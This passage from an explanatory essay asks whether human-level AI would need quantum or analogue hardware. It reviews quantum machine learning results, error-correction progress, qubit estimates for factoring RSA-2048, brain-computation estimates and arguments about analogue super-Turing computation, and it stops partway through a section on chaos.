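Researchers can avoid barren plateaus with methods such as using shallow circuits or building in the symmetries of the problem. Marco Cerezo and colleagues pointed out in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023) that the known methods work by confining the calculation to a small part of the 2ⁿ-dimensional space. But if that part is small enough for the gradients to survive, it is often small enough for a digital computer to simulate. Melchor Hernandez, Pastorello and De Palma showed in *Efficient classical computation of the neural tangent kernel of quantum neural networks* (2025) that a digital computer can also efficiently calculate the expected output of a broad class of very wide quantum networks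 after training, so these networks cannot give a quantum advantage.

Cerezo and colleagues did not claim to have proved their argument for every circuit. In some cases the digital simulation works only after a quantum computer has supplied some measurements. The argument is also mostly about circuits with random starting points, and a good first guess might put the training program in a region with useful slopes. Elies Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2024) constructed models that can be trained but that, under standard assumptions, no digital computer can efficiently imitate. They left open whether the models are useful.

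Spiropulu and Neven give a more general reply. Engineers discovered by trial and error that ordinary neural networks work, and theorists still cannot fully explain why. Quantum networks might surprise us in the same way once quantum computers are big enough to test them on realistic data. This possibility is a reason to run the experiments, but it isn't evidence of how they will turn out.

### Why a quadratic speedup may not pay

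Parts of AI involve search or optimisation, which a quantum computer can often speed up at least quadratically, as Grover's algorithm does for search. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer asked when such a speedup would give a practical advantage. They compared a single graphics chip of a kind already on sale with a future quantum computer, about which they made generous assumptions, including that it had 10,000 logical qubits.

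Suppose, in round numbers, that the chip does 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second and the quantum computer does 10⁴, since each arithmetic operation takes several logical ones. To search N candidates, the quantum computer needs about √N checks instead of N, but each check takes it 10¹⁰ times as long, so it catches up only when √N reaches 10¹⁰. At that point, both machines take about 12 days if each check is a single arithmetic operation. If each check takes a thousand operations, which is still very few for AI, they take 32 years. With more chips sharing the search, the quantum computer would take even longer to catch up.

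Hoefler and colleagues concluded that quadratic speedups are not enough and that people should look for cubic or larger speedups on problems with little data and a lot of calculation. Even using all 10,000 logical qubits, their machine could take in at most about a gigabit of data a second, far less than the graphics chip.

Later work has not overturned this. Spiropulu and Neven themselves note that quadratic speedups appear only over long running times, and that larger speedups exist only for very specific optimisation problems. Faster quantum hardware would help, though, because the break-even time is proportional to the square of the time per quantum operation. A machine ten times as fast would break even a hundred times sooner.

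### Learning from quantum data

Quantum computers have a proven advantage when the data are quantum states. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues showed this in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2022). They considered an experiment that produces many copies of an unknown state of n qubits. The conventional approach is to measure each copy separately and analyse the results on a digital computer. The alternative is to hold two copies in a quantum computer and measure them together.

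The difference comes from the uncertainty principle. A qubit has two properties, X and Z, which correspond to the direction of a particle's spin along two different axes. Measuring one disturbs the other, so each copy reveals only one. With two copies, one can measure the product of the two X values and the product of the two Z values together, because the disturbances cancel. The average of each product is the square of the average for a single copy, so it gives the size of that average but not its sign. A state of n qubits has 4ⁿ properties of this kind, and joint measurements give information about all of them together. The number of copies needed for joint measurements grows at most in proportion to n, whereas Huang and colleagues proved that measuring the copies one by one takes exponentially many.

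The experiment used up to 40 qubits of a Google processor, enough for two copies of a 20-qubit state, and up to 1,300 gates. Despite the noise, the joint measurements did much better than separate ones. A better digital algorithm could not remove this advantage, as one might for factoring, because the separate measurements do not contain the needed information.

Sending quantum states from sensors straight into a quantum computer could matter a lot for physics. Spiropulu and Neven imagine using this in the search for dark matter, for instance, though the links between sensor and computer still need work. This approach doesn't help a machine that learns from books, pictures and computer code, because those are stored as ordinary bits.

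### Oracle sketching

In 2026 a group from Caltech, Google, MIT and the company Oratomic proved an advantage for ordinary data too (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*). Their method, quantum oracle sketching, uses a stream of examples to build the oracle, which is the step where a quantum algorithm accesses its data. The method needs no QRAM.

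Suppose there are a thousand addresses, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the algorithm needs to flip the sign of the amplitude of every address that holds a 1. The computer receives a million examples, each giving a random address and its contents. If the content is a 1, the computer rotates the amplitude of that address by a thousandth of a half-turn. It then discards the example. Each address comes up about a thousand times, so the small rotations add up to roughly a half-turn, which flips the sign. The errors stay small because a rotation at one address leaves the others unchanged. However, the algorithm needs fresh examples each time it consults the data, and the total number of examples grows as the square of the number of consultations.

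Zhao and colleagues proved that a small quantum computer can use this method to classify data, reduce data to their main patterns, and solve linear equations. The number of qubits grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. A digital computer that sees the same stream of examples needs a memory nearly as large as the problem, even with unlimited time between examples. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers on film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells.

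These estimates come from digital calculations, since no existing machine could run the method at this scale. They also count logical qubits, not physical ones. The proof that digital computers need so much memory uses specially constructed hard cases, so a digital computer might need less memory for film reviews. The data must also meet certain conditions, such as each item having only a few non-zero features. If the data stream repeats itself, the method needs proportionally more examples.

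More importantly, the quantum computer's advantage is in memory, which is cheap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a digital computer that can store the whole dataset needs about as many steps as the quantum computer, and may finish sooner because its operations are faster. The film reviews would fit on a phone. The advantage would matter more where data arrive too fast to store, as at the Large Hadron Collider, which keeps perhaps one event in 100,000.

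Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, examined what running the method would require. The quantum state has to stay intact until the entire data stream has arrived, and the machine has to accept new data in the middle of a calculation, which existing quantum computing services are not designed to do. Markidis tried computing all the rotations in advance for a DNA sequence-matching task, but this gives up the proven memory advantage, and the circuits were still too deep for existing machines.

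In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, one of the researchers is enthusiastic about the long term but says that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. The article compares quantum AI today with machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on simpler methods that they could analyse mathematically.

### Quantum language models in 2026

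Several groups have tried putting quantum circuits into language models. *Circuit Hypernetworks for Quantum-Augmented Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a system that designs a small quantum circuit for each word or word fragment and feeds the measurements back into an existing digital model, whose weights stay fixed. The circuits ran on a 156-qubit IBM processor, so the set-up works on real hardware. But a digital computer had already trained the main model, so the experiment does not show that the quantum part makes training cheaper.

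*Trainable Quantum-Native Language Models* (2026) describes a more thoroughly quantum system, which stores the preceding text in qubits and measures them to choose the next character. On real hardware, the system produced a short string that the paper calls "letter-shaped and weak" and explicitly does not offer as evidence of language quality.

Comparisons of training time have not favoured the quantum versions either. In *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), training a model of about 890 million weights took between 3.2 and 7.8 hours with quantum layers and 6.6 hours without. The quantum runs had a stricter rule for stopping early, so the shorter times do not establish a speedup. *Quantum-Inspired Self-Attention in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports better text from a tiny model with simulated quantum parts, but training took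 orders of magnitude longer. Much of the extra time went to simulating quantum operations on a digital computer, so it is weak evidence about the speed of a real quantum computer.

*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026) estimates the full running time of one quantum training method for models of a useful size. The method rewrites gradient descent as a much larger set of linear equations, which an error-corrected quantum computer then solves. Under the paper's assumptions, the quantum computer becomes faster than an ordinary processor only in runs longer than 10¹⁹ seconds, on networks with more than 10²⁰ weights. Such a run would last more than twenty times the age of the universe, and the network would be over a hundred million times the size of one with a trillion weights. This method therefore offers no practical help, though another quantum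 method might do much better.

### Does general intelligence need better chemistry data?

Spiropulu and Neven's case is more convincing for AI used in science. Digital AI learns chemistry partly from calculations of how electrons behave, and those calculations are least accurate for some of the most interesting molecules. A quantum computer could give the AI more accurate calculations to learn from. It could also simulate matter inside a fusion reactor, where conditions resemble those in Jupiter's core and experiments last less than a billionth of a second. In both cases the quantum computer would produce the training data, and the network that learns from it can run on ordinary chips.

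None of this is necessary for human-level AI. Spiropulu and Neven's first example of a task beyond digital AI is factoring a 2,048-bit number, but people cannot do that either. Chemists work without simulating molecules exactly in their heads, and they use a computer when they need a better calculation. A digital AI could likewise send a job to a quantum computer.

Spiropulu and Neven also argue from first principles that, because the laws of physics determine which computations are possible, the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful kind of computation that physics allows. This may well be true of the best AI anyone could build, but human-level AI only has to match people. To show that it needs a quantum computer, someone would have to find intellectual work that people do well and digital machines cannot do with reasonable resources.

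## How far is quantum hardware from the size AI would need?

Even if some part of AI needed a quantum computer, the existing ones are far too small and unreliable to help much. In 2026 the leading machines had roughly 50 to 150 physical qubits and had errors in about one in a thousand two-qubit operations. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the usual benchmark for a useful quantum computer, takes about a billion operations or more, so at that error rate almost every run would fail. Combining many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit would fix this, but it requires a much bigger machine.

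### Why qubit counts mislead

A qubit adds little to a machine if its errors ruin the calculation or if it can interact with only a few others. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) gave four leading machines random programs of increasing size and recorded the largest one each could run accurately enough. A program's size is the number of one-qubit rotations plus twice the number of two-qubit gates. To measure accuracy, the team followed each program with its reverse, which should return the qubits to their starting state. The team included staff of the quantum computer maker Quantinuum.

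| Machine | Type | Physical qubits | Largest program | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | superconducting | 105 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | superconducting | 156 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | trapped ion | 56 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | trapped ion | 98 | 1,504 | 303 |

IBM's machine has the lowest score despite having the most qubits. Superconducting qubits like IBM's are circuits on a chip, and each connects to only three or four neighbours. A gate between distant qubits has to go through the ones in between, and every extra step adds errors. Quantinuum's machines use ions (charged atoms) as qubits, and electric fields can bring any two together. Moving the ions takes time, so Willow, which is superconducting, works about 66,000 times faster than Quantinuum's Helios. None of the machines used more than 16 of its qubits in its best run.

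Proctor and colleagues did not test the other main types. Neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms in place with laser light, and photonic machines use particles of light. Topological machines would store each qubit in a collective state of many particles, so local noise would hardly disturb it. Microsoft announced a topological chip in 2025, but physicists outside the company disputed the evidence that it worked.

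On the same scale, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes a program of about 250 million operations, over 100,000 times as large as any in the table. Adding more physical qubits of the same quality would not close this gap, because the largest program a machine can run has roughly 1/(2p) operations, where p is the probability that each operation fails. With one error in 10,000 operations, the limit is roughly 5,000 operations.

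### How error correction works

A quantum computer can look for errors by checking whether several qubits agree, without measuring any of them individually. Measuring a qubit would destroy its superposition, and the computer can't keep backup copies because quantum mechanics doesn't allow an unknown state to be copied. In the simplest scheme, three physical qubits represent 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The computer checks whether the first and second agree, and whether the second and third agree. If only the first pair disagrees, the first qubit has probably flipped. The checks give the same results for 000 and 111, so they don't destroy a superposition of the two.

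This three-qubit code detects flips between 0 and 1 but not changes of sign between the parts of a superposition. The surface code, which detects both, arranges qubits in a square grid. It uses d² data qubits and d² − 1 qubits that check for errors, so one logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Here d is the code's distance, the smallest number of errors that can change the logical qubit undetected. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors.

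Larger codes can correct more errors, but they also have more parts that can fail. They help only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold. Below it, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p/threshold)^((d+1)/2)

Each time d rises by 2, the logical error rate therefore falls by a factor of Λ = threshold/p. If p is half the threshold, Λ is 2.

In 2022, Google's best chip was close to the threshold but not clearly past it. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) estimated that its components had to improve by at least 20 per cent. Willow then passed the threshold. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) reported a Λ of 2.14 and a logical error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle at distance 7, where a cycle is one round of checks. The logical qubit used 101 physical qubits (97 for the code and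 4 to remove a particular kind of error) and lasted 2.4 times as long as the best of them.

The error rate must fall by a factor of 1,430 to get from 0.143 per cent to one error in a million cycles. Each increase of 2 in the code distance divides the error rate by 2.14. Nine increases would reduce it by a factor of about 940 and ten by about 2,000, so ten are needed. They would raise the distance from 7 to 27, at which one logical qubit requires 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits.

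A larger Λ reduces this number. If engineers halved Willow's physical error rate, Λ would double to 4.28 and the distance-7 qubit would make 16 times fewer errors. Distance 15, which takes 449 physical qubits, would then be enough. At distance 27, the logical error rate would be about 16,000 times lower than with Willow's current physical error rate.

The best measured Λ is 12. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, achieved it on Helios with a related design, the colour code, which takes (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits including those for checking. At distance 7, with 73 physical qubits, Helios made about five errors per million cycles. Google has since improved Willow to 772 errors per million, according to UA.News' *Quantinuum claims quantum error correction record*. Extending the measured trends gives the following sizes for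 one logical qubit:

| | Λ | Physical qubits for one error in a million cycles | For one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow (2024) | 2.14 | 1,457 | 7,937 |
| Willow with physical errors halved | 4.28 | 449 | 2,177 |
| Helios | 12 | 121 | 661 |

The last column is the least certain, because the trend might not continue that far. Google Quantum AI tested this on a 72-qubit chip with a simpler code, an extended version of the three-qubit scheme, at distances up to 29. The error rate stopped falling at about one in ten billion. About once an hour, something the researchers could not identify disturbed a patch of roughly 30 qubits. An older chip had bursts of errors every ten seconds, and changing its circuit design fixed them, so the hourly bursts may also be fixable.

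The Helios error rate of five per million comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, so the true rate could easily be three or nine per million. According to UA.News, Quantinuum projects that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion, while a superconducting machine would need about 900,000. By the formula above, 100 such logical qubits would take about 66,000 ions, with data qubits alone accounting for roughly 30,000. The projection may assume that the data qubits share or reuse the checking qubits.

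### From storing qubits to calculating with them

The Willow and Helios records are for memory, which means keeping one logical qubit intact, and calculations are harder. Lavasani and colleagues also ran gates on pairs of logical qubits at distance 5, with about seven errors per 100,000 gates, but these were all Clifford gates, a limited set that a digital computer can simulate efficiently. A full quantum computer needs at least one other kind of gate, usually the T gate, which consumes a specially prepared qubit called a magic state. Making magic states reliable enough often uses more of the computer's resources than any other part of a calculation, and Lavasani and colleagues list it as a step still to demonstrate with their code. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved, praised the work but said it remained to be seen whether errors would stay this low in more complex operations,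 according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*.

Superconducting machines have the same difficulty. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor (2026)* describes logical gates on a real chip and simulates them with larger codes. In the simulations, errors fell clearly with code distance for all the gates only when the physical error rates were half their present values.

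The number of logical qubits can be misleading, just as the number of physical qubits is. Infleqtion, which builds neutral-atom machines, ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026) points out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the code has distance 2. Such a code can detect a single error but not locate it, so operators usually discard the run and start again. That works for short programs, but they would have to discard almost every run of a long one.

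IBM and the University of Chicago ran the largest logical calculation described here. They used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, with an error rate about a tenth that of the physical qubits, according to UA.News' *IBM completed a complex quantum computation in 15 minutes*. The task was to sample from the output of a random program, which tests the machine but has no direct practical use.

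Proctor and colleagues also ran their benchmark on Helios with up to eight logical qubits. The largest successful program had only 40 operations, compared with 1,504 on the bare physical qubits. They used a simple error-correcting code, and better ones exist. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions (2026)*, for example, describes a code on Helios that stores two logical qubits in 20 data qubits. Still, the benchmark gives a good idea of the overhead of error correction at this size. Proctor and colleagues expect error correction to become worthwhile with about 20 to 30 logical qubits made from 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones.

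### Factoring as a yardstick

Researchers have studied the resources needed for factoring more carefully than those for almost any other quantum calculation, because factoring could be used to break RSA-2048 encryption. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney (2025) cut the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. Both estimates assume a square grid of qubits, one error per 1,000 gates and a million error-correction cycles a second.

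In Gidney's calculation, about 1,400 logical qubits hold the numbers. Most are idle at any moment, so a denser code can store 1,280 of them at 430 physical qubits each, or 550,400 in all. The other 131 are in use and need 1,352 each, or 177,112 in all. A further 170,352 physical qubits provide working space and make the magic states. The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounds up to a million to leave some slack.

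A run takes about 12 hours, and the whole calculation needs about nine runs. At a million cycles a second, 1,600 logical qubits (rounded up, including working space) go through 7 × 10¹³ qubit-cycles in 12 hours. Gidney therefore aims for an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ qubit-cycles, which gives each run a 93 per cent chance of finishing without an error. That rate is about 100,000 times lower than the limit Google found in its tests with the simpler code. About a dozen of the unexplained bursts would occur during a 12-hour run on that chip.

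Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten under the same assumptions about hardware. The lower estimates of 2026 change the assumptions:

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | 20 million | 8 hours | square grid, 0.1% error |
| Gidney (2025) | under 1 million | under a week | the same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) | under 100,000 | a month | 0.1% error, many more connections |
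| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) | 22,593 | 3.14 days | qubits that almost never flip |

*The Pinnacle Architecture (2026)* uses codes that pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones, but each physical qubit has to connect to about ten others, some of them far away. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities (2026)*, from Google, argues that such a chip might be harder to build than a much larger one with simple connections, and that these codes lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred.

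Cat qubits are superconducting qubits whose design strongly suppresses flips between 0 and 1, so the error-correcting code mainly has to deal with sign errors. The estimate of 22,593 qubits depends on flips being extremely rare. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits (2026)* estimates that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if a flip happened about once an hour.

*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues (2026)* lists estimates for neutral atoms that go as high as half a million atoms for breaking RSA-2048. The lowest, by Madelyn Cain and colleagues, puts the minimum for running Shor's algorithm at about 10,000 atoms. But atoms and ions are slower than superconducting qubits. *The Pinnacle Architecture* assumes 1,000 cycles a second for ions. Even with one error in 10,000 operations, a million ions would take almost three months to do what a million superconducting qubits could do in eight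 hours.

The estimated size of the machine has fallen at least twentyfold since 2019, and much further under the most optimistic assumptions, mainly because algorithms and error-correcting codes have improved. But the lowest of these estimates for RSA-2048 is still more than a hundred times the number of qubits in any machine that Proctor and colleagues tested.

### How large a machine would AI need?

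Nobody has a credible estimate of how many qubits human-level AI would need, because nobody has found a quantum algorithm that does a necessary part of the work. We can estimate the size of the machine only for some narrower tasks.

The smallest tasks are those of Zhao and colleagues, such as classifying film reviews, which need fewer than 60 logical qubits. If each logical qubit had to reach an error rate of one in a trillion, 60 would take about 480,000 physical qubits of Willow's 2024 quality or 40,000 of Helios's. This rough calculation leaves out the qubits needed to make magic states, and the tasks might tolerate a higher error rate or need a lower one.

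For chemistry, Proctor and colleagues cite a more careful estimate, that calculating an energy level of the iron-molybdenum cluster in nitrogenase needs 1,459 logical qubits and a billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The number of these gates is a standard measure of the resources a quantum computation needs, because each one uses up magic states. Gidney's factoring method needs 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, so a machine that could factor RSA-2048 could probably also produce accurate chemistry data for a digital AI to learn from.

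Training a large language model is much further away. The training text takes up thousands of gigabytes, and Dalzell and colleagues cite an estimate that a quantum memory for just 8 gigabytes would take quadrillions of physical qubits.

### How AI is helping to build quantum computers

Digital AI already helps people build quantum computers, most clearly with decoding. In decoding, a digital computer infers from the results of the checks after each cycle which errors caused them. Many combinations of errors can produce the same results, and a wrong guess can change the logical qubit.

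Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit is a neural network that learns to do this from examples, which come from both simulations and the quantum chip itself. With this kind of decoder, Willow's distance-7 error rate was 0.143 per cent, compared with 0.171 per cent for the best conventional decoder that Google Quantum AI tried. The improvement required no extra qubits. But the neural network took 24 microseconds per cycle, while the chip completes a cycle every 1.1 microseconds. Many calculations have to wait for the decoder, so a slow one builds up a backlog that can make the running time grow exponentially. Google's real-time decoder was fast enough but less accurate, with an error rate of 0.35 per cent in a separate distance-5 test, compared with 0.27 per cent for the neural network.

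Decoding speed is less of a problem for trapped-ion machines. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural decoders on simulated data, and on a single graphics chip both ran about ten times faster than Helios could run its error checks. At distance 5, they failed 37 and 29 times in 21,600 runs, compared with 17 for the best conventional decoder. Training on data from the real machine might improve them.

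AI also designs quantum programs. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to search for better versions of Gidney's method. One version needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates instead of about 6.5 billion, but 2,433 logical qubits instead of about 1,400. Random tests would not catch arithmetic errors with a probability of about one in ten billion, so the researchers proved mathematical limits on them. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote a version of the factoring algorithm and its resource count that a computer can check line by line.

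These advances will probably bring quantum computers sooner, but they all came from AI running on digital chips. This fits Goertzel's suggestion that digital AI might make the quantum breakthroughs rather than have to wait for them.

### When could such a machine arrive?

If human-level AI needed a quantum computer that could factor RSA-2048, it could not arrive before that computer was built. Proctor and colleagues estimate that the largest program Quantinuum's machines can run has doubled in size about every 1.4 years. At that rate, growing from 1,504 operations to the 250 million needed for RSA-2048 would take a little over 17 doublings, or about 24 years, which puts the date around 2050. Program size on IBM's machines has doubled every 2.1 years, so they would take until about 2070.

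These dates assume steady progress on physical qubits, but that progress will probably level off. Error correction could make progress much faster once machines are large enough to benefit from it. The Vanguard USA reports that Quantinuum plans to have Apollo, a fully error-corrected machine, available by 2029, and some roadmaps schedule scientifically transformative machines for the early 2030s. Proctor and colleagues calculate that meeting the early-2030s dates would require progress about four times as fast as it has been. Gidney does not expect a quantum computer large enough to break vulnerable encryption by 2030, but recommends phasing out that encryption after 2030 as a precaution.

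On this assumption, human-level AI would be unlikely before the early 2030s and might well take decades longer, since someone would also have to find an algorithm that made the machine useful for AI. If digital chips are enough, delays in quantum hardware need not hold up human-level AI.

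## Can digital chips match the brain, or is analogue hardware needed?

People who favour analogue hardware have argued that digital chips might be too slow or use too much energy to match a brain. They have also argued that continuous quantities, such as voltages, might give the brain some extra computing ability that no machine working in 0s and 1s can have. The evidence on these two claims is quite different.

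### How much computing does a brain do?

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which act on other neurons at junctions called synapses. The usual way to estimate the brain's computing power is to multiply three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He assumed the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can model that with one addition. Modelling all the synapses this way would take between 10¹³ (10¹⁴ × 0.1) and 10¹⁵ (10¹⁵ × 1) operations a second.

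Older estimates were often higher because they assumed faster firing. Bostrom's 1998 figure of about 10¹⁷ operations a second assumed 100 spikes per neuron per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain does not have enough energy for all of them to sustain that rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

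But one addition per spike may be too few. A spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith also cites, allowed 40 operations for that alone. Synapses also change as we learn, and a neuron may combine its inputs in complicated ways. Allowing for these things, Carlsmith found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible.

Carlsmith also considered three other methods. One scales up from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. Hans Moravec, for example, put the work of the retina at 10⁹ calculations a second and arrived at 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Another uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computation. The last, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, uses the amount of communication between neurons. Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and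 gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

These numbers are rough. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus and suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. He was also estimating how much computing power would be enough, given the right software, rather than the minimum needed. A better design than the brain's might need less.

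Estimates for copying the brain in finer detail are much higher, up to 10⁴³ operations a second for the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith ignores most of that detail, arguing that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells.

### Chips in 2026

When Carlsmith was writing, a leading AI chip could do about 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost around $10,000. The Nvidia H100, which came out two years later, does about 10¹⁵ at the precision commonly used for AI. By August 2026, the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had the computing power of about 1.11 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an estimate from a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts, and the site had cost $35.8 billion. That works out at about $32,000 and 850 watts per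 H100-equivalent, which gives the following figures for matching one brain:

| Operations a second | Place in Carlsmith's estimates | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | bottom of the range | 0.01 | $320 | 9 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | more likely than not enough | 1 | $32,000 | 850 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | top of the range | 100 | $3.2 million | 85 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | under 10% chance of needing more | 1 million | $32 billion | 850 megawatts |

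Colossus 2, an existing data centre, therefore reaches even the figure in the bottom row. Tim Dettmers, who in 2020 called AGI physically impossible on classical computers, estimated in 2015 that the brain performs about 10²¹ operations a second. By that estimate, the data centre does about as much arithmetic as a brain.

The table uses peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and it leaves out memory. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a synapse-by-synapse copy of a brain would fill between 1,250 and 12,500 of them, however few operations it needed. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, could not store its 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Colossus 2 could hold several times that amount.

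Training a network requires computation beyond what is needed to run it. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith uses as an example took a billion times as many operations to train as it takes to classify one picture. People learn with much less computation. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, which Colossus 2 at peak speed could do in about 15 minutes. Nobody knows how to train a machine to human level with that many operations. Doing so would require a learning method we don't have, and faster hardware would only partly make up for the lack of one.

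### A weight with infinitely many digits

If the brain can do things that no Turing machine can, none of these comparisons matters. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag gave the best-known mathematical argument that analogue machines have such powers. They studied networks with a fixed number of artificial neurons, each holding a number between 0 and 1. At every step, each neuron multiplies the numbers held by other neurons by fixed weights and adds up the results. Totals below 0 become 0, and totals above 1 become 1. The connections can form loops, so the network can keep computing for any number of steps.

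What such a network can compute depends on its weights, as *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) sets out:

- With whole-number weights, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape.
- With fractions as weights, it is equivalent to a Turing machine, because a neuron can store a whole tape as the digits of one number.
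- With arbitrary real numbers as weights, it can do more than any Turing machine.

The extra power comes from information stored in the digits of a weight. If all computer programs are numbered, there is a decimal whose nth digit is 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. A network with this number as a weight can solve the halting problem for program n by reading the nth digit, which it finds by repeatedly multiplying by 10 and dropping the whole-number part.

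Siegelmann and Sontag's proof uses a more elaborate code. One weight encodes an infinite series of logic circuits, one for each length of input, and a network of about 1,000 neurons decodes the right circuit and runs it. A large enough circuit can contain a table of answers to every yes-or-no question of a given length, so the network can answer any such questions, including non-computable ones, though it may need exponential time. If it has to run efficiently, it can still do some things that a Turing machine can't, but it probably can't solve NP-complete problems.

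The mathematics is right, but the answers are already in the weight, so the network doesn't compute them. Someone could encode them in the amplitude of a quantum gate in the same way. Siegelmann and Sontag suggest that nature might supply such weights, since a physical constant like an electrical resistance could be a non-computable number that affects a system's behaviour even though nobody can measure it exactly. *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) presents this kind of model as a natural account of computing in the brain.

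Almost every real number is non-computable, so in that sense such constants would be easy to come by. But a constant with random digits only gives the network random bits, which a digital computer can also have. To solve the halting problem, the brain would need a constant whose digits happen to encode the answers, and there is no known reason why it should have one. Siegelmann and Sontag also point out that replacing the constants with fractions would leave the network's qualitative behaviour the same over any finite time, which would include a human lifetime.

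### What noise does to the extra digits

A more decisive objection is that real brains are noisy. Suppose random disturbances change a stored number by about one part in a thousand. The first two or three digits remain accurate, but the rest are lost. Multiplying the number by 10 to reach the later digits also multiplies the error by 10.

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that noise, however small, removes the extra computational power of analogue networks. The state of a network is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a box. Noise blurs the point into a cloud of probabilities. If two clouds overlap almost completely, the network will behave almost identically from then on, so it can't reliably give a different answer in each case. The box has room for only a finite number of clearly different clouds, so the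 network in effect has a finite number of states, which makes it a finite automaton.

The theorem needs only a mild assumption about how smoothly the noise is spread, which the ordinary bell curve meets. It holds even if the network has unlimited time and infinitely precise weights, and it covers networks of spiking neurons. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, by Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, later extended the result to a wider class of noisy machines. Siegelmann was one of the people behind the original claim. The paper also cites a proof that bell-curve noise restricts analogue networks further, to tasks where the answer depends only on the last few inputs.

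A laptop has limited memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton with an astronomical number of states. Like any finite automaton, it cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string contains as many 0s as 1s, because it eventually runs out of states to count with. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that brains are weaker than laptops, though it removes the reason for thinking that continuous quantities make brains stronger than Turing machines.

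The noise in the brain is also substantial. Carlsmith cites one estimate that a neuron's voltage carries 6 to 7 bits of usable precision, and another that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits. Some synapses respond to fewer than one spike in ten. Standard digital arithmetic uses 32 bits, and Carlsmith guessed that 8 would be enough to model the effect of a spike.

### Does chaos defeat digital simulation?

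A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow until they greatly change its later course, as happens with the weather. Digital computers have to round numbers, so they cannot follow a chaotic system exactly for long. The science writer Roger Highfield (2026) warns in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* that a digital simulation of chaos can eventually become "a different creature altogether". For this reason, he doubts the common assumption that a digital computer can reproduce whatever a brain does.

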